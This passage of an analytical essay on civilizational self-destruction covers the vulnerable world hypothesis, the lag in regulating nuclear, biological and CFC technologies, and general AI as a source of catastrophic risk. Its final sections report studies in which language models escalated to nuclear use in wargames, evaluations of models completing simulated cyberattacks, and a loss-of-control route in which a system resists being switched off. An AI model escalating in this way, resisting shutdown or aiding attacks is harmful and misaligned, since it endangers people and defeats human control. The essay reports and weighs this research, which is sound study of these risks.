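| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many people gain from an action that does slight harm each time but is devastating in total | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C |
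| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by mistake | A physics experiment that turns Earth into an exotic form of matter |

The formula for E actors fits Type 1 best. Even there, the danger also depends on how much harm each actor can do. Bostrom imagines that a team of five people with moderate skills needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. In Type 2a there may be only two actors, but each has a reason to strike first, so the danger does not depend on wider access or unusual motives.

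Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen has proposed a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range.

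Nielsen also describes a planet whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and would have no idea of their danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Once chemists there learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, as chemists on Earth can without this danger, they could ignite the sand. The burning magnesium would take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the land.

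The example was meant to show that a deadly invention can look impossible until somebody understands it. It also shows that the urn can differ from place to place. Nielsen similarly argues that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems exposed to it, which are a product of history as well as physics. If black balls depend on local conditions, some civilizations will face fewer of them than others.

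Bostrom's definition of devastation is also much milder than the destruction needed to explain the Fermi paradox. The threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, a worse loss than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but some seven billion would remain alive. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis that involves extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Something like this version is necessary to explain the paradox, but most of his examples support only the weaker one.

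### Policing and world government

A civilization in a vulnerable world could still survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom considers four ways to do so and thinks that the first two, restricting technology and changing people's motives, can help only a little. Stopping all invention would require halting research everywhere, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Von Hoerner thought surviving civilizations might choose such stagnation. A more modest policy would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This would give a civilization more time, but it would fail if no adequate protection is possible.

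As for motives, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of a Type 1 disaster by only 5% or 10%, whereas in the formula for E actors, half as many attackers means about half the yearly risk. The results differ because we don't know how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, or a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to ruin civilization could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the original number and half of it. If the range covers four powers of ten, the chance of that is about 7.5%.

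This leaves preventive policing and global governance. In Bostrom's picture of extreme surveillance, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. This policing could stop individuals with easily made weapons, but it wouldn't restrain the states that run it. To solve the first-strike problem, the world would need an authority able to forbid the weapons that create it and inspect for them. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance, since a pandemic that kills billions could start in one country that refused to watch its citizens.

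Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He argues for acting early, because the warning before a catastrophe might last only days or hours. This makes the choice harder, since a society would have to build the system and accept the risk of tyranny before knowing whether a black ball exists.

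Errors are a separate problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Even at exactly one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse eight million people, a thousand for each real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could falsely accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If it also missed 1% of the plotters, 80 would remain free, which is too many if one is enough to end civilization.

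In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the system could create the people it is meant to catch. He argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. More surveillance could then produce more people with apocalyptic motives, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. In the formula, a defence that stops half of all attacks has no net benefit if it also doubles p.

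A character in a novel can illustrate this mechanism but isn't evidence of how strong it is. Still, the objection exposes a gap in Bostrom's case, because his calculation holds people's motives constant even as the state makes everyone wear a camera around their neck.

In addition to Bostrom's remedies, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people can find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. But a map that helps regulators find a dangerous technology could help an attacker find it too. Nielsen recounts that the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor once told a journalist, in general terms, that a crude bomb could be very simple. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Building that bomb would still have required plutonium, which is scarce, but a weapon made from common materials would have no such barrier.

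Nielsen also asks who would pay for protection. Safety benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of it. He considers taxes on technologies that endanger others, and new financial instruments that would reward protective work. These measures wouldn't require everyone to wear a surveillance tag, but they rely on incentives, which have little effect on someone who wants to destroy civilization whatever the consequences.

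### Accidents without malice

Perfect policing would not prevent a disaster that nobody intends. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientists calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons (range 4 to 8). They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would add nothing to the yield, but it added a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons. If the mistake had been in the earlier calculation and the atmosphere had been flammable, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

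The chance of a mistake limits how much any such calculation can reassure us. Suppose scientists put the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error. An error is then a million times more likely than the calculated disaster, and most of the real danger lies in the cases where the scientists are wrong.

Planetary-scale engineering could create dangers of this sort. *Geo-engineering Gone Awry* (Ćirković and Cathcart, 2003) uses as its example planetary scientist David Stevenson's 2003 proposal to send a probe to Earth's core. A thermonuclear explosion of several megatons would open a crack in the ground, and engineers would pour in at least 100,000 tonnes of molten iron containing a small probe. The weight of the iron would drive the crack downwards, carrying the probe to the core in about a week. The paper suggests that the crack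 might act like an artificial volcano, releasing greenhouse gases from the crust and mantle until the planet became too hot for people.

They then extended the scenario to other worlds. If complex life needs a geologically active planet, as the "rare Earth" theory holds, then every technological species lives on a planet where such an accident is possible. Older planets may also have been more active, because they formed when the galaxy had more of the radioactive elements that heat a planet from within. They cite an estimate that the average Earth-like planet is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than Earth. The oldest civilizations, whose absence is hardest to explain, would therefore have faced the greatest danger.

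The physical case is weak. Ćirković and Cathcart describe how gas might escape but do not estimate how much, and Earth's own volcanoes have vented gas throughout the history of complex life without making the planet uninhabitable. A species would also have to attempt such a project before settling anywhere else. Ćirković and Cathcart call their idea only a partial solution and think it naive to expect any single cause to explain the silence.

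The possibility of accidents weakens one hopeful reply to the self-destruction argument, that wiser or gentler species would be safe. A peaceful civilization with a world government could still get a calculation wrong. But it would be less likely to hurry than the scientists of 1945, who worked under the pressure of war, and it could postpone a risky test indefinitely. Ćirković points out that a civilization with settlements in space could carry out dangerous experiments far from home, but he does not expect humanity to have that option soon.

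## How well institutions have controlled dangerous technologies so far

The argument's second premise is that control lags behind destructive power. We can test this only on our own civilization, which has had nuclear weapons for 81 years and genetic engineering for a little over 50.

### Why rules come late

The pacing problem arises partly because a company can sell a product as soon as it works, while a legislature has to find a majority for a new law and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. By the time a rule takes effect, it may describe a version of the technology that nobody uses any more. Unless voters demand action, politicians also gain little from addressing a threat that is global and unlikely to strike while they are in office (Beard, Rees and colleagues, *The Era of Global Risk*, 2023).

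The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time smog and congestion were obvious, cities had grown up around the car. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies that they could correct or abandon cheaply if something went wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

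How quickly institutions must regulate a technology depends on how soon it could do irreversible damage. If a pollutant takes 50 years to do such damage, a treaty after 20 years may prevent most of it, but a treaty after two years would be too late for a weapon that could destroy civilization within a year of its invention.

### The Baruch Plan and the first nuclear treaties

The Collingridge dilemma explains little of the delay in controlling nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, everyone knew the harm, and only one country had the bomb. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for control to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security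 Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs. Bostrom's remedy of an authority above the states thus had a serious trial at the start of the nuclear age.

The plan failed because the two countries disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were in place, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own weapons work while its rival kept a monopoly. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began, which would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. The commission approved the plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The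 Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first binding international rule on nuclear weapons, apart from an earlier treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. It came 18 years after the first bomb and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It didn't limit how many weapons a country could own, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 between them.

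The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs. It recognizes five nuclear powers, which promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the two largest arsenals, first agreed to limit them in 1972 with SALT I, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

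### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

John F. Kennedy repeatedly warned that nuclear weapons would spread fast. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints an early warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964. At a press conference in March 1963, he said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There were only five at the end of 1964 and probably six by 1970, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

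Kennedy's mistake was common. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, calls the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons relatively successful.

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the treaty. In the wording given in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, Kennedy expected ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful". The low number may show that the effort succeeded, or that fewer countries wanted the bomb than he supposed. Taiwan and South Korea stopped their programmes under American pressure, while Sweden studied a bomb for years and decided against it. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers have long shared a single view of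 nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm". If so, the many failed forecasts may all repeat one mistaken assumption, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring what the treaty achieved.

### Warhead totals

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it had fallen 83% to about 12,187, with most of the reduction in the 1990s. The United States and Russia still own about 86% of the total.

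The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 9,745 warheads were available for military use in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. The total, including retired warheads, fell by only about 50 over the same year. An estimated 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those that Russia and the United States dismantle each year.

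### Two false alarms

Even a smaller arsenal is dangerous if a government fires it by mistake. On 9 November 1979, data for a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of a launch.

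Four years later, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Much of this account comes from Petrov himself, and nobody can know whether his superiors would have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack.

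The American crew discovered the error through a routine comparison with other sensors, whereas much more depended on Petrov's judgement in his case. The American forces learned from their mistake and moved such tests to a separate site, but this could not have prevented the new false warnings that a faulty computer chip produced in June 1980.

### The end of New START

In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this statement with helping to bring about two treaties: one in 1987 that eliminated a whole category of missiles, and START I in 1991, which made large cuts. The last treaty in the series, New START (2010), limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic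 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

Neither side has announced a build-up beyond the old limits. Russia says it will keep to them as long as the United States does, but Washington never formally answered the offer, according to the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis in *The 700 Club* (2026). When the two countries last exchanged figures, for September 2022, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. A few Cold War agreements survive. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, mentions one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental war, which does not limit weapons.

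Diplomacy in 2026 has produced little to replace the treaty. In May a conference of the NPT's 191 members ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, repeated the sentence from 1985 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the statement.

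Lewis suggests that each of the three presidents pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. He estimates that China has about 492, so no country would have to make cuts, and satellites could count the weapons. The pledge would not limit warheads, and Lewis presents it only as a way to gain time for talks. Such a modest step would now count as progress, which shows how much control has been lost since the 1990s. The second premise holds if the gap between power and control widens for any reason, including the lapse of old controls.

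### Biology

Germany began infecting horses and mules with anthrax and glanders in 1915, during the First World War. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons 13 years later, when it took effect in 1928. Countries could still develop and store them until the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 60 years after the first German attacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it and then expanded its own secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military cause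 only in 1992. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The objection has some force, because a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

Scientists moved much faster when they regulated their own research. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety precautions. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, only four years after Berg's experiment, but they bound only laboratories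 that took NIH money. The rules became looser as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. In every known organism, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, urged in *Science* that nobody make such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought the necessary techniques were at least ten years away.

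Mirror bacteria are a rare exception to the Collingridge dilemma, because biologists can foresee the harm, at least in outline, from what they already know, and no industry yet depends on the bacteria. However, no treaty prohibits them, and the appeal not to create them works only as long as every capable laboratory respects it.

### The ozone layer

The clearest success is the control of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists introduced in 1928 as safe fluids for refrigerators. Nobody suspected a danger for more than four decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. By then industry was making about 800,000 tonnes of CFCs a year.

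The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989, 15 years after the warning about CFCs and 61 years after their invention. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol. It has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

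Several things made phasing out CFCs easier than nuclear disarmament. A few companies produced most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected from far away, whereas biological weapons inspectors have no comparable measurement. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell.

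| Technology | Starting point | First binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, testing | First bomb, 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 years |
| Nuclear weapons, spread | First bomb, 1945 | NPT, 1970 | 25 years |
| Nuclear weapons, size of arsenals | First bomb, 1945 | SALT I, 1972 | 27 years |
| Biological weapons, use | German attacks, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1928 | 13 years |
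| Biological weapons, possession | German attacks, 1915 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | 60 years |
| Combining DNA | First experiment, 1972 | US guidelines for funded research, 1976 | 4 years |
| CFCs | Warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 15 years |
| Mirror bacteria | Warning, 2024 | No treaty | Still open |

The lags depend more on who would lose from a rule and whether anyone could detect a violation than on the passage of time. They do not grow steadily longer, though a simple version of the second premise might suggest they would. Rivals are slow to accept limits on technology that protects them from each other, and agreements mean less when cheating is easy to hide. The premise is therefore stronger for weapons than for pollution.

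### Learning or luck

On a hopeful reading of this record, institutions learned in time. They cut nuclear arsenals by more than four-fifths, kept the number of nuclear states to nine and stopped the destruction of the ozone layer before it became severe. The repairs after the 1979 false alarm show the same learning on a small scale.

Others give luck more of the credit. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. Luck played a large part even in the ozone case. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone nearly 100 times as effectively, atom for atom, and Crutzen thought there would then have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone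 understood the cause. The 15-year lag was short enough only because the chemists of 1928 happened to choose chlorine.

Nuclear weapons have also been easier to control because bomb-grade uranium is difficult to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That isotope decays faster than the rest, and two billion years ago its share was more than 3%. A species that mined uranium that early in its planet's history would need only about a third of the effort to enrich it for a bomb, and its inspectors would have many more possible bomb-makers to watch. Humanity's success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is therefore an uncertain guide to whether other civilizations could do the same.

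### What survivors can infer

According to the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, many debates about nuclear weapons come from a wish to understand why there has never been a thermonuclear war. The peace since von Hoerner's calculation doesn't show that the risk was small, because it is hardly evidence even against his figure of a 10% risk per weapons cycle.

Survivorship bias weakens the inference further. Suppose 1,000 safe planets each had a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and 1,000 dangerous ones had a 3% risk. After 77 years, the time since the first Soviet nuclear test, about 926 of the safe planets and 96 of the dangerous ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all of them would find a record of 77 years without extinction. If they all concluded that their planet was safe, about nine in ten would be right. If dangerous planets had been ten times as common at the start, about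 half of the historians would be wrong, even though their records would be the same. Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all, since nobody could have observed their own extinction.

Survivorship bias is complete only when a disaster leaves nobody to record it. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, including historians, so the fact that none has happened since 1949 is evidence that the risk has not been very high.

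A clean record could mean that few dangerous events occurred or that defences stopped them all. Near misses are useful evidence because people survive them and can count them. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 show that dangerous events did occur, but they are weaker evidence of how well the defences worked. Suppose there have been ten alarms since 1949 as serious as Petrov's in 1983. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving all ten was 90%, and the yearly hazard would be about 0.13%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of surviving all ten was still 35%, and the yearly hazard would be about 1.3%. The number of alarms is also uncertain because governments keep such events secret, and Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s.

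The difference hardly shows over 77 years, but it would matter a great deal over the 500 years a civilization might need to found independent settlements. On the pessimistic assumption that every such war ends civilization, about half of all civilizations would survive those 500 years at a steady hazard of 0.13% a year, but only about one in 700 would at 1.3%.

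## General AI as a weapon and as a strain on governance

A general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can, could raise both parts of the hazard rate. Attackers could use it to cause dangerous events more often, and governments that relied on it or competed over it could become worse at stopping those events.

### Bailey's case for AI as the Great Filter

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrived at AI mainly by eliminating the alternatives. He cited an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000. He set climate change aside because it is slow enough for people to respond. He thought nuclear weapons an unlikely filter because humanity has survived them so far, governments fear retaliation and the bombs are hard to make. That left newer technologies that people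 cannot easily control, and he considered AI a likely candidate.

Bailey also compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species. The Neanderthals disappeared after meeting modern humans, and he feared that people might do no better against a more intelligent competitor. He based this fear on two of Bostrom's ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can have any final goal, however intelligent it is, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would still have reason to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, resources and power. Bailey recommended that governments consider a worldwide moratorium on some kinds of AI research.

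Bailey's argument by elimination fails if any cause he eliminates is still possible. He treats humanity's survival of the Cold War as a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, even though he explains that survivors underestimate the disasters that would have killed them. He dismisses the idea that life rarely begins on the grounds that Earth should be a typical planet, but every observer lives on a planet where life began, however rarely that happens. The comparison with Neanderthals is also loose, since they needed the same land and food as modern humans, whereas AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply.

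Bailey acknowledges that no astrobiological evidence supports his idea. A machine that replaced its makers might spread between the stars, which would leave the silence unexplained. He also says little about how building AI would lead a society to collapse, though there are at least four possible routes.

| Route | Cause | Possible effect | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Each rival fears falling behind | Rivals use unsafe systems and stop cooperating | A race does no damage until something else goes wrong |
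| Machine-speed crisis | Automated warnings and advice leave little time to think | A false alarm or a bluff leads to nuclear war | People still decide whether to launch |
| Wider access | AI gives unskilled attackers expert help | Cyber or biological attacks become more common | Advice does not supply practical skill or defeat good defences |
| Loss of control | A system acts against its makers' intentions | Nobody can stop it | The system must keep running after people try to switch it off |

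None of the evidence so far shows a complete route from AI to global collapse. Each study or incident covers only part of a route, usually the beginning. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Rivals racing to arm

Two states can end up in an arms race that both consider worse than mutual restraint. This happens if each would most like to be the only one with the weapon, and ranks neither having it second, both having it third, and being the only one without it last. Each state then does better by arming, whatever the other does. Michael Garrett, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), notes that this kind of competition could lead countries to adopt AI early, with weaker safeguards.

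Fear of an accident can make a state prefer to stop racing if its rival stops too. Suppose a state thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as leading the race would be good. If its rival has stopped, racing makes sense only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If the added risk is higher, each state would rather stop as long as the other does, and the main difficulty is checking that the other has. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell what a data centre is computing. Inspectors would need access, and a dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

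AI companies face a similar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safeguard, although the rivalry is commercial, and the loser goes out of business rather than being defeated militarily.

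An arms race is dangerous because hurried rivals test their systems less, talk to each other less and let those systems make decisions that they would otherwise leave to people. A race alone does not destroy a civilization; the Cold War rivals built huge arsenals without fighting a nuclear war.

### Crisis decisions at machine speed

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether a warning of five American missiles was real. If one country uses AI to respond faster, its rival has less time to decide and a stronger reason to automate as well. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting another incentive to automate: a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out.

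Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the replacement was visible only to the side that had chosen the original action.

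In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, anything from an alert to an attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

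GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Deadlines also raised its share of wins from zero to 75%. A safety test without time pressure would have missed these changes.

The games also encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. He did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell how much of the violence came from the models rather than the rules. People might also be quick to use nuclear weapons in a game if they knew that nobody would die.

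A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, which were expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was asking for advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

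The two studies count different things, which explains part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent, a deadline and something to win.

Jensen and colleagues' more worrying result is that the models often answered the same prompt differently. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer in Petrov's position who consulted such a model might get different advice if he asked again. But consistent answers are not always safer, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the one that most often recommended using nuclear weapons.

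The answers also depended on the adviser's country. Across all the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack when that country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. Real differences in nuclear policy may explain some of this gap. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

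AI advice could also make cooperation harder. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should cooperate with an arms-control agreement, two of the models, GLM and Gemini, answered no about 70% of the time. But the models could only choose yes or no. In a smaller test that also let the models write their own answer, they did so 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation under certain conditions. Some of the apparent opposition to arms control therefore came from the yes-or-no format.

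Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, but they cite a 2024 study in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That simulation had no nuclear options.

The least certain step in this route is the one from a model's advice to a launch. Seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can easily verify these promises, and a person with three minutes to decide may simply accept what the computer recommends. Still, no model's advice is known to have brought a government closer to nuclear war. AI might also help expose false alarms, since a reliable system could compare sensor data faster than the American officers did in 1979.

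### Cyber and biological attacks by more people

If AI doubles the number of people who can cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk roughly doubles under the formula for E actors, unless defences also improve.

In computer security, AI can already do much of an expert attacker's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

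Ten attempts are too few to show much about the difference between the two versions of Mythos. If they were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. Other results show the trend more clearly. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, and no model could complete any of those before April 2025.

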